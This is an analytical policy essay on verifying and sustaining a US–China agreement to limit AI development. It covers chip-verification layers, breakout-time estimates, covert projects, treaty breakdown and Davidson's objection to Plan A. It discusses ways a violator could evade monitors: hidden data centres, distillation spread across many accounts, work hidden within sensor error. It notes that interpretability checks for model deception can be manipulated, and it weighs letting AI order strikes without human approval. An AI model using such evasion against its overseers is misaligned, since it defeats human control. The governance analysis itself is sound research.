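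The signs in the table would be hard for a government or company to fake. More meetings and warmer statements are weak evidence of progress, because leaders can produce them without changing anything.

| Why there is no agreement | First move | Sign that it is working |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders doubt the danger | Share tests under parallel safety, and brief lawmakers where there is an elected parliament | A government delays one of its own country's models because of a test result |
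| Leaders disagree about how likely the danger is | Draft a conditional treaty | Both governments accept a written test and pay for inspectors before it is triggered |
| Leaders fear the danger but distrust each other | Use the incident channel, then exchange small, reversible inspections | A government reports an embarrassing incident before the other discovers it |
| Both sides expect to win the race | Compare estimates of chips and capabilities; McGuire would add pressure | The two governments' private estimates of the gap move closer together |
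| They cannot agree who gains | Open separate talks on compute, chips and market access | Each side names terms it would accept, and both complete a first small exchange |
| Companies fear losing ground to rivals at home | Put evaluators inside the companies, then make testing compulsory | A company postpones a release on an evaluator's advice and its rivals accept the same rule |

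## Detecting secret violations and limiting what they gain

A government that signs an AI agreement may break it in secret. China might do so to escape a race it is losing, and the United States might do so to protect its lead. Inspectors have to catch a dangerous violation before breakout time runs out. A violator with very few chips works slowly, which gives inspectors more time. Planners therefore try both to improve detection and to limit what a violator could gain before being caught.

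### Checking declared chips and finding undeclared ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes a system in which each country would confidentially declare its large clusters of AI chips and the work it does on them. Inspectors would then have two tasks. They would check that the declared work follows the rules, and they would look for work and clusters that the country had left out.

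To check declared work, inspectors first have to confirm that a company trained the model it reports, and trained it as described, because the company might show them a harmless substitute. They can then test whether the rules allow the model. To find undeclared work, they have to account for all the computing time in known data centres, since a company could declare ten months of serving customers and spend the other two months of the year on forbidden training. They also have to search for hidden data centres.

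A rational violator will target the weakest of these four checks. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false reports, 90% of forbidden models and 90% of misused data centres, but only 40% of hidden ones. The violator would build a hidden data centre, and catching 99% of false reports instead of 95% would make no difference. Baker and colleagues add that a violator might combine several violations that are each too small to notice. They would therefore set a lower threshold for each check than for the agreement as a whole.

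Inspectors count chips because electricity and algorithms are harder to track. Electricity has many innocent uses, and an algorithm fits on a memory stick. But counting chips cannot show whether a rule is good. For example, a model might pass an agreed safety test that misses what makes it dangerous. A reader of AI Futures Project's newsletter raises a similar worry about methods that look inside a model for signs of deception. The reader cites Anthropic research from July, which found that the inspectable part of a model makes up less than a tenth of its activity and that people can manipulate that part.

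### Six layers of checks

The RAND paper describes six "layers", each a set of methods that could in principle carry out all four checks. Using several layers would give inspectors largely independent evidence.

| Layer | How it works | What it relies on | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of its work | Trustworthy chip makers, and seals that show tampering | Versions exist but are probably hackable, and insecure chips may need replacing |
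| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Taps that both sides have examined, and secure computers for the analysis | Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but the analysis needs more research |
| Sensors | Meters record power use, and inspectors repeat samples of the declared work | Good estimates of how much power each job should need | Engineers could fit them to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
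| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Many people knowing about the violation, and one of them being willing to talk | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices who lie badly | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | The agencies' skill, and other countries' willingness to believe them | In use already |

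Security features in chips could let inspectors test a model without being able to steal it. In one such method, Confidential Computing, both sides first examine a test program. The company then encrypts its model and the inspectors encrypt their questions, so that only that program, running on a particular chip, can read them. The program gives a short result, such as a pass or a fail, and the chip adds a digital signature to prove which program ran. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. However, the method is safe only if the chip is secure. A Chinese inspector would have to trust a chip that an American company designed, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept that without examining the design.

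Sensors remove some of the need for trust. If a company declared that 10,000 chips spent a month training one model, inspectors could pick a few stretches of the training at random, repeat them on computers that both sides guard, and check whether the intermediate results match. Power meters would show whether the chips had done anything else that month, but the readings would need to be precise. If they had a 5% margin of error, a company with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000.

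Whistleblowing works best against big projects. If each of 500 people who knew about a violation had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one of them did. With 50 people, the chance would be 22%. A government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so each person's chance of reporting may be far lower in an authoritarian state or a military laboratory.

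Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months, but MIRI's draft would monitor clusters of more than 16. A cluster just above that limit needs few staff, and its work could fall within a sensor's margin of error. Only chip features and network taps might work at that scale. A halt with such a low limit would therefore depend heavily on the police and on its research ban, at least until the hardware improves.

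### Starting before there is an agreement

Some layers would take much longer to prepare than others. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could offer some assurance after relatively little work, but violators could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. *Introducing Plan A* allows one to two years for its monitoring equipment, and the earlier estimates for strong chip features are three to seven years. If governments began this work only after signing, they would rely mainly on spies, interviews and whistleblowers for at least the first year.

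The United States began Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests, in 1959, four years before the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect. It launched its first detection satellites in October 1963, within days of the treaty taking effect. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites Vela as a model for AI. The paper also calls for a red team, a group that tries to defeat the verification equipment, with authority over the tests and a commitment to publish failures. Publishing a weakness helps people who want to exploit it, which is a reason to test now, while engineers can still fix the design and no agreement depends on it.

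Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly conclude that near-term research and changes in government policy could make a later agreement cheaper to verify and ease security concerns. They expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. This suggests that the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November would be hard to verify, since a drone is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

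Some of the early work is engineering. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to set up divisions to build verification devices, according to Rodriguez and Cox. AI Futures Project is especially keen on equipment that would restrict an existing data centre to running models, so that it could keep serving customers during a pause but not train new ones.

Tracking chips is more urgent still, because a government that plans to cheat will start hiding them before it signs. AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, beginning a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80% interval and assumes that American officials carry out Plan A's policies competently. An effort that began three years earlier would presumably get more. If inspectors arrived only after the signing,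 the hidden chips would already have been missing from the records for a long time.

### How long a hidden project would need

Breakout time, the time a violator needs to gain a decisive advantage, determines how quickly inspectors must detect a violation. Suppose inspectors need nine months to notice a forbidden project and three more to confirm it, and the honest country then needs a year to restart its own work. In that case, the agreement protects that country only against violators whose breakout time is longer than two years.

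*Introducing Plan A*, from AI Futures Project, estimates that inspectors can locate 98.5% of existing chips, so a violator might have the remaining 1.5%, or one chip in 67. The group also estimates that cutting research compute tenfold makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A 67-fold cut equals 1.82 tenfold cuts. If every tenfold cut has the same effect, the slowdown is 6 to the power of 1.82, or roughly 26, with a range of about 10 to 44. An explosion that would take one year with all the chips would then take about 26 years with the hidden ones.

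*Introducing Plan A* puts the time at "somewhere north of a decade", which is near the bottom of that range. One reason for caution is that the company that would otherwise win the race has only some of the world's chips, and it uses many of those to serve customers. The table shows how much this matters, assuming half of all chips serve customers and the leading company has a quarter of the rest.

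| What the hidden project is compared with | Its compute as a share of this | Slowdown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the world's AI chips | 1.5% | 26 times | 10 to 44 |
| All the chips that do AI research | 3% | 15 times | 7 to 24 |
| The leading company's research chips | 12% | 5 times | 3 to 7 |

If the leading company could complete an intelligence explosion in one year, the hidden project would need about five. That is still a long time to keep a large secret, but it is much less than 26 years and less than a typical arms control treaty lasts. But if the leading company needed only three months, the hidden project would need about 16 months, and the two-year deadline above would be far too slow.

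Other uncertainties favour the inspectors. A share of 1.5% is slightly above the top of the group's 0.1–1.4% range. *Introducing Plan A* also applies its 98.5% figure to all existing chips in one place and to China's chips in another. If China had about 15% of the world's chips and hid 1.5% of them, the hidden project would have 0.2% of the world total and would run more than 100 times slower than the whole world could. The ratio describes a tenfold cut and may not hold for a much larger one, because a very small project might be unable to run some important experiments at all.

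A slow project also gives inspectors more chances to find it. If they had a 10% chance of finding it each year, a 26-year project would have a 6% chance of staying hidden throughout, compared with 35% for a ten-year project and 59% for a five-year one. To keep the five-year project's chance below 10%, inspectors would need a 37% chance of finding it each year.

To win, a covert project has to stay hidden and progress fast enough. In its story, AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10%. This seems reasonable if breakout takes more than a decade, but optimistic if it takes five years, unless inspectors are very good. By 2040 in the story, governments are confident that no covert project exists. Their confidence comes partly from better lie detectors and from AI auditors that can examine secret work without revealing it, but nobody has shown that either will work well enough.

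### Theft, better algorithms and cheating to gain time

The calculation assumes that a hidden project has to develop its own model, but it could steal one instead. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China's motives for such theft were growing. The best models now give an advantage in cyber operations, and when a company withholds one, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a foreign government may have to steal it to learn what it can do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software vulnerabilities, which make them more attractive targets. Thieves might take model weights, algorithms, training know-how or chips.

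Stealing model weights would give a secret project a more advanced starting point, but would do less to speed up its later progress. If the stolen weights put the project halfway through an intelligence explosion, a breakout time of five years would fall to two and a half. The project would still have few chips, so even though its stolen model might be the world's best AI researcher, it could run relatively few copies. Under Plan A, the danger would be greatest in the mid-2030s, when the legal models match top human experts and a single theft would give the violator all that progress.

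Even if a model's weights are locked up, a hidden project can learn from the model's answers. In a process called distillation, developers train a new model to imitate the outputs of a better one, which any paying customer can collect. AI Futures Project would like better ways to limit how much capability can leak this way. Companies could watch for customers who ask millions of systematic questions, but a government could spread the questions across thousands of accounts.

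Better algorithms could matter even more. If hidden researchers' algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would make up for a 67-fold shortage of chips in less than four years. The hidden chips could then do what all the world's chips could do when the agreement began. If algorithms became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, this would take more than ten years. Breakout time under Plan A therefore depends on the plan favoring larger training runs over better algorithms. The hidden chips would also become a smaller share of the total as the legal stock grew, whereas their share would stay the same under a halt, where nobody adds chips.

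One reader of the group's work finds even a small hidden stock of chips alarming. The group's median estimate for a secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which the reader says is enough to simulate at least 1.5 million human brains, by one estimate of the brain's computing power. An efficient enough algorithm could therefore make the hidden chips very dangerous. An AI Futures Project author replied that this is a reason to rely on chips for progress, and that the estimate did not yet account for the chance of detection. The author did not say what would happen if the project's researchers discovered such an algorithm themselves.

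A violator may also sign an agreement merely to slow its rival, as the newsletter reader mentioned earlier suspects of China. But the agreement would slow the United States just as much if China complied. The delay therefore gives China a reason to sign, and a covert project is worthwhile only if it gains China something more.

A covert project might be worth starting even with a small chance of victory. Suppose China values an honest agreement at 60 points, a secret victory at 100 and exposure at 40, because exposure would restart the race. With a 10% chance of victory, cheating brings an expected gain of 4 points, while exposure would lose China 20. China therefore expects to gain from cheating unless the chance of exposure is at least 20%. AI Futures Project concludes from the low chance of victory that a covert project would not be worth starting, but this follows only if exposure is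 fairly likely and damaging. A state might also keep a hidden project as insurance in case the other side abandoned the agreement. Better inspections and a credible response to exposure would discourage covert projects in all these cases.

### When training becomes cheap

Verification gets harder every year even if nobody cheats. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the price of computation falls 30% a year. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall by a factor of more than four annually. A model that cost $10 billion to train in 2030 would cost about $7 million in 2035 and less than $100,000 in 2038. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold each year, it would cost about $220 million in 2035 and $22 million in 2038. At the faster rate, monitoring that once covered a few dozen companies would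 have to cover every university.

Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably cannot keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI systems, so that governments understand each new danger and prepare defences before it spreads. This makes sense for cyberattacks, because companies can fix their software before attackers get a new model. It is much less reassuring to anyone who thinks superintelligence would escape control no matter who built it, because there may be no defence to prepare.

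**Tighter thresholds.** The obvious response is to keep lowering the limits, as would be necessary under the MIRI draft if its research ban failed. The objection is that monitoring would eventually reach ordinary people. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that this is a long way off. It compares the rules on AI chips to American rules on controlled medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. It guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about average among American industries to among the most heavily regulated, while adding perhaps a few percent to the price of chips.

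The same essay considers whether a violator could use phones and laptops instead. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and laptops, which nobody could enlist in secret. The largest successful training run across scattered sites so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised chips. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to reach twice today's level, Plan A would limit their sales or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. On current trends, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

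These answers are convincing for the next few years but weaker for the 2030s, because the 5–10% would shrink too. If algorithms improved threefold each year for three years, a model as good as today's would need only 0.2–0.4% of today's phones and computers. That is still many millions of devices, and connecting them would be very difficult, but the margin would be disappearing at about the time Plan A needs it most.

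**Limits on research.** Restricting research would slow the algorithmic progress that makes dangerous training cheaper. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed keeping AI research secret. Only researchers with security clearances could learn advanced methods, and the United States and China would each keep officials in the other's laboratories at all times. The reader argues that most progress has come from researchers giving their ideas away, as Google did when it published the transformer design that OpenAI and Anthropic later built on.

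Secrecy would probably slow the field but not stop it. The reader also thinks that if only Washington and Beijing had a very efficient algorithm for superintelligence, human extinction would still follow within three years with 95% probability. On that view, secrecy only gains time. Secrecy would also make it illegal for a scientist who discovered a loophole in the agreement to warn the public about it.

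A narrower rule would restrict only experiments that need a lot of compute. Another participant in the discussion claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, governments could slow most progress by controlling large experiments, without policing what researchers say to each other. AI Futures Project treats the effect of such limits as an open question, and the answer matters a great deal for Plan A. If small experiments were enough for progress, the group says, governments would need another method, such as limiting the total number of chips. Planners should want research on this question before they choose between a cap on chips and a ceiling on capabilities.

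Plan A requires companies to make their research fully public. Rival researchers, who know best what a suspicious experiment looks like, would then help inspectors spot violations. A violator would gain nothing by stealing algorithms that were already public. Legal projects would all use the latest methods, so a hidden laboratory would have trouble getting ahead of them.

But publication would help the hidden laboratory too. If it raised the laboratory's yearly improvement from 1.5-fold to twofold, the time needed to make up a 67-fold shortage of chips would fall from about ten years to six. Publication is safe only if governments can limit the number of published improvements or make sure they help large projects much more than small ones. The AI Futures Project hopes to encourage algorithms that work only at large scale, but researchers do not yet know how to do this reliably.

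A milder version, which the group calls filtered transparency, might be easier to pass. Auditors could see the research but release only some of it to the public, which would keep the most efficient algorithms from violators. But fewer people would be looking for danger, and auditors allowed to ask only particular questions would have to guess in advance where the danger lies.

None of these responses is good enough alone. Limiting large experiments looks like the best place to start, because the chip monitoring that an agreement needs anyway could enforce most of the limits. Thresholds could then fall slowly instead of by two thirds a year. Full publication is harder to recommend until we know how much small experiments can achieve, because governments could not take back a published algorithm.

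### The people who judge the evidence

Officials have to interpret the evidence that instruments produce. They decide whether a gap in the power records comes from a faulty meter or a secret training run, and whether a company's safety argument is sound. Critics of Plan A object that it has many tools for gathering evidence but few safeguards against officials who misread it because they want good news or are under pressure. *AI 2040* itself describes possible failures in which the monitoring works but regulators defer to the companies, or leaders underestimate a risk because they want to succeed.

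On 22 September 1979, for example, a Project Vela satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over a remote part of the southern oceans. The suspects included Israel and South Africa, and a confirmed test would have given President Carter an awkward decision before an election. The White House appointed a panel, which concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. Many intelligence analysts thought it was, and historians still argue about it. The panel may have been right, but nobody could be sure that politics hadn't influenced its conclusion.

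Honest officials will face the same difficulty because most alarms may be false. Suppose the chance of a violation in a given year is 5%, and a sensor detects 90% of violations but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. After an alarm, the chance of a real violation is only 32%, so an official who suspects a faulty sensor is usually right. If an independent network tap with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 81%, which is the best argument for having more than one layer.

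More layers cannot protect against a biased official who reviews all of them. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it about 98% of the time. But if the officials in charge explained away the evidence in three cases out of ten, only about 69% of violations would get a response, and a seventh layer would hardly help.

Officials who want the agreement to last have a reason to overlook a Chinese anomaly, while those who want to leave it have a reason to call the same anomaly a violation. Each government will also tend to be more lenient with its own companies than with the other's. Joint teams would balance some of these biases, but they could deadlock. Publishing the raw readings would let outsiders check the officials' judgement, but it could force a government to react publicly to a reading caused by a broken meter.

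Plan A's supporters can answer that incentives matter more than character. If both governments expect to lose if the agreement collapses, neither needs especially virtuous officials to keep it. This argument addresses deliberate cheating well, but it is weak against wishful thinking, because an official who sincerely believes an alarm is false thinks there is nothing to lose.

A better remedy is to make the first response to an alarm so little trouble that nobody has much reason to avoid it. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site, and then demand closer monitoring there. If doubts remained, it could ask for a temporary halt to the cluster or impose partial penalties. They also suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own machines or territory.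 A government that reported a violation promptly would look less complicit than one that waited for foreign inspectors to find it.

The two governments could make the early steps automatic. Any cluster whose power readings did not match its declaration would stop until inspectors had explained the difference. Honest companies would lose a few days when meters were faulty, but no official would have to decide whether to risk a dispute with the other government. The rule would not help with a suspected secret data centre, because there would be no declaration to check and no agreed way to shut the site down. Officials would still have to decide whether to accuse the other government on evidence that might be wrong.

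## When an agreement breaks down

A state can escape an AI agreement without cheating, either by announcing that it is leaving or by staying and gradually ceasing to do what it promised. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats this as a bigger danger than secret violation. Its author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the legal ones, or comes close enough to force them to act, at around 20%, which is higher than the figure in Plan A's own story. The essay also cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or badly degrading within ten years.

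### How two nuclear agreements ended

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped long before the limits ended. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, the two governments agreed to stop inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the limits, but it no longer followed the verification rules or attended the commission that handled disputes.

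Putin later offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response. Hours later, Trump said that it was "badly negotiated" and that he wanted a new one (DW, 2026). His officials also wanted China in the talks (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). There was still no replacement in October, when VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported a Kremlin appeal for urgent negotiations.

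The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement because of an election. In 2015 Iran had accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Trump campaigned against the deal and withdrew from it in May 2018, although IAEA inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then broke them one after another. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions that September. The United States and Israel began another round of strikes on 28 February 2026, according to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026).

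A war over something else damaged one agreement, and a change of president damaged the other. Neither collapsed because inspectors had found a secret programme, so better detection would probably not have saved them. An agreement on AI would face both dangers, and Taiwan is the obvious place for such a war.

### How long agreements last

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, measured how long American agreements survive, using all 7,966 that the State Department listed between 1982 and 2012. They include formal treaties, which need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and executive agreements, which need at most a simple majority in each house of Congress. In an earlier draft, Nyarko estimated that a typical treaty had a 15% chance of ending during the period, and a typical executive agreement 50%. Spread evenly over 30 years, those are yearly risks of about 0.5% and 2.3%.

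Choosing a treaty may not in itself make an agreement last longer. A president who can persuade 67 senators to approve a treaty probably has enough support to sustain an agreement in any form. *Samsons or Methuselahs*, a reply to the study, questions whether a quantitative comparison can capture the legal reasons for choosing one form over the other. The figures also come mostly from agreements that countries have little reason to break, on matters such as double taxation and the return of stolen vehicles. The "typical" agreement in the model is a defence agreement with Mexico.

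Arms control has a worse recent record. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that the most durable verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of discovering it. Two governments that feared superintelligence would be in that position.

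Even a modest yearly risk that an agreement will end becomes a large risk over enough years. If the risk *r* is the same each year, the agreement's chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Where the figure comes from | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Nyarko's typical treaty | 95% | 90% |
| 2.3% | Nyarko's typical executive agreement | 79% | 63% |
| 5% | Illustration | 60% | 36% |
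| 6.7% | The ten-year estimate for an AI slowdown | 50% | 25% |
| 9% | The five-year estimate for an AI agreement | 39% | 15% |

The last two rows are estimates from Plan A. They are consistent only if the yearly risk of breakdown falls over time, from about 9% in the first five years to a little over 4% in the next five. Extra effort to hold an agreement together is therefore most valuable at the start.

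For a given average risk of breakdown, uncertainty about that risk also raises the chance that an agreement lasts. Suppose an agreement is equally likely to be sturdy, with a yearly risk of 1%, or fragile, with a yearly risk of 9%. The average is 5%, but the chance of lasting twenty years is 48% instead of the 36% implied by a certain 5% risk, because a sturdy agreement usually lasts that long. This is somewhat encouraging for a planner who wants a long halt, but the agreement is still slightly more likely than not to fail within twenty years.

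### What the nuclear cases leave out

Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons favour an AI agreement. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo points out that a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to harm the country that owns it, but he thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers. A government that believed this would have reason to keep its restrictions even after its rival left the agreement.

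Staying in an AI agreement would cost more than staying in New START did. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American security think tank, argues that it is a mistake to count and cap AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the real contest is over chips, factories and talent. Giving up warheads did not make voters poorer, but companies that could earn trillions of dollars if their country left an AI agreement would lobby for withdrawal every year.

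The nuclear cases are least useful for predicting what happens after an agreement breaks down. When New START expired, the United States and Russia could each still destroy the other, and neither could gain a decisive advantage in a few weeks by building more warheads. If Plan A broke down, the two sides might be in a much more dangerous position.

### Davidson's objection to Plan A

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A could lead to a much faster intelligence explosion than the one it prevents. The plan holds back software from about 2030 but lets the stock of chips keep growing, which he compares to stopping a fire at a city's gates and then filling its streets with dry wood. He calculates from the plan's own growth rates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033, and another 100 times as much by 2040.

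More compute would make an explosion faster. Davidson assumes a speedup of about fivefold for each tenfold increase in compute, slightly below the sixfold figure that AI Futures Project gives. By his calculation, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The table repeats the calculation for AI Futures Project's central estimate and for both ends of its range.

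| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are hard to take literally, because they come from applying the same ratio four times, and some experiments and training runs would take days however many chips a company had. Davidson's argument does not depend on them, since an explosion that took a month would still leave governments very little time to notice and respond.

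Chips are only part of the problem, because a state that left could also start using, all at once, every published algorithm that the Consortium had banned. More companies and countries would acquire enough chips for an intelligence explosion of their own. Each would have reason to fear that another might start first, and so a reason to start before the others.

This objection is stronger for people who are more optimistic about how AI would go without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion was almost certain to kill everyone anyway, Davidson says, making it faster would hardly matter. Suppose the plan has an even chance of collapsing. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% without the plan, 10% if it holds and 70% if it collapses, the plan lowers the risk from 50% to 40%. But if the three figures are 20%, 5% and 50%, the plan raises the risk from 20% to 27.5%.

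Davidson also thinks a collapse would leave China much stronger. In his account of Plan A, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 the United States has 35% and China has 20%, and China has learned all the published algorithms. If a race began then, China might well win, and he thinks that could produce a single global dictator. He does not consider this decisive, because he expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more, and he is sympathetic to it overall.

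### Data centres that the rival can destroy

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that a larger stock of chips could easily make a failed slowdown worse than no slowdown. To address this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". After the agreement, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would keep working only while they received encrypted messages from the rival government. If the agreement failed, both countries would lose the new chips and return to roughly where they were before it.

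The data centres' locations are meant to make them easy to destroy. The United States could not defend data centres in Mongolia against China, so it would wreck them as it left, and nobody would need to bomb them. If they were in Texas, the United States might try to keep them, which could lead to war, or China might decide that attacking was too much trouble, and the chips would survive.

Forethought gives three reasons for doubt. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation. By then, an intelligence explosion could be over, or the violator could have copied its new model elsewhere. Destruction could also be slow if the violator had disabled the off-switches and flown in troops to guard the buildings. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the region around its own data centres, but that would not help with a third power such as Europe. If some European data centres were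 within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within its reach.

The third doubt, which worries Davidson most, is whether a government would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear would protect the violator. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return. China would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could replace the American data centres, and by the 2030s these could make up most of the physical economy.

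The growth of that economy would weaken the threat. Suppose a race is worth 100 points to China if it ends well and none if it ends in disaster. If destroying both sides' data centres would leave China with 60 points, it should do so once it thinks the chance of disaster is above 40%. If it also had to destroy the factories and robots, leaving it with only 20 points, that chance would have to be above 80%. A frightened Chinese government in 2030 might carry out the first threat, but few governments would carry out the second, and American leaders could work this out too.

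Davidson suggests a possible fix, which is to let highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval. This would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the economy. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, it would be nearly 10% over ten years. It would also give weapons to AI when the plan assumes that nobody fully trusts it. A better first response is to stop sending the messages that keep the chips running, since a government that had made a mistake could start sending them again.

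The host countries may refuse. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country on the grounds that it is an easy target for the United States. Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. He adds that making facilities vulnerable does not necessarily make anyone safer. In a crisis, for instance, each side might strike early for fear that the other was about to copy its models and leave. The same risk of escalation makes threatened sabotage unattractive as an end state.

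### Capping chips, and whether a halt avoids the problem

Davidson would start the other way around, with governments banning new AI chips and chip factories while letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. Less computing power would then be available for a sudden advance, so a pause would be more stable and a collapse of the agreement less dangerous.

Davidson admits that this has drawbacks. Companies with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable, ordinary language, but a shortage would put companies under pressure to use smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can interpret. Software also leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does. One of his remedies is to write software that runs well only on the legal projects' chips.

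He is unsure which route is safer, so he argues mainly for keeping options open. Governments that began with software could build more chips later if they needed them, but those that began with chips would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories to change course, and the owners would fight it.

This is a good argument for delaying the growth of compute, but software progress is also hard to reverse. If the agreement collapsed after years of such progress, every country would keep it, including any with hidden chips. The best version of the cap would therefore let capabilities rise slowly and keep the most efficient methods unpublished, which would mean giving up much of Plan A's transparency.

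*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* roughly estimates the odds of a great future at 95% after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50% after ten years of a slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. These odds are only weak evidence against Davidson. The 50% figure assumes that the caps make no exception for safety research, which a careful version would. The 95% figure assumes that the plan goes as described, so it leaves out the 50% risk of breakdown.

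A halt would leave less computing power available to fuel an intelligence explosion if the agreement broke down, but it would not remove the risk. People could keep using existing AI, and companies would want more chips to run it, so the stock of chips could still grow unless governments also limited production. Technical progress would also make a later build-up cheaper. If the price of computation kept falling by 30% a year, the same money would buy about 35 times as much after ten years. At Davidson's ratio, a one-year explosion would then take about a month once somebody had bought the chips. Buying and installing them would take time, which would give other countries some warning.

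A halt could go further by closing chip factories and destroying some of the existing chips. That would make a collapse much less dangerous, but it would also make the agreement much harder to sign. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the 50% risk of breakdown makes a halt worse than Plan A. The same risk is a reason to prefer a halt for someone who doubts that governments would really destroy their data centres.

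### Making it harder to leave

Governments have less drastic ways to hold an agreement together. The most common is a notice period. Nyarko cites the legal scholar Barbara Koremenos, who found that 70% of a random sample of international agreements include rules for withdrawal. New START, for example, required three months' notice. The delay gives diplomats time to repair the agreement and the other side time to prepare.

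Three months' notice of withdrawal could be far too long for an AI agreement if the leaving state can train freely while the others wait, since a two-week intelligence explosion would be over before the notice expired. It could also be far too short if a remaining state needs a year to rebuild its laboratories. The notice period should therefore begin with a shutdown of the leaving state's largest clusters, under inspection. Even then, a state may ignore the rule. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended its withdrawal a day before the three months were up, and claimed in 2003 that it had only one day of notice left to give. It tested a bomb in 2006. A frightened rival would also know from the notice period exactly how long it had to attack.

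Graduated penalties deal with the slower kind of breakdown, in which a state stops complying without leaving. The Iran nuclear agreement had an unusually strong version. If one of the parties complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. The mechanism brought sanctions back in 2025, but it did not restore the limits on Iran's nuclear program, because the United States had already left the agreement and Iran had little to gain from complying again.

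Penalties can also reduce the transparency that an agreement is meant to provide. After Russia suspended New START, the United States retaliated by withholding some of the information it had shared under the treaty, which left both countries knowing less about each other's arsenals. An AI agreement should punish violations by withholding chips or market access, and never by reducing inspections. The penalties also have to rise fast enough to deter repeated violations, because a state that lost only a little trade for each small one might decide to continue.

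Shared benefits give a state something to lose by leaving an agreement. Ongoing benefits that stop when the state leaves, such as access to new models or the yearly right to buy more chips, work best. Benefits that the state can keep, such as Plan A's published algorithms or chips that nobody can switch off, make leaving easier. However, once a country depends on ongoing benefits, whoever controls them could threaten to cut it off in an unrelated dispute, even if it has kept to the agreement.

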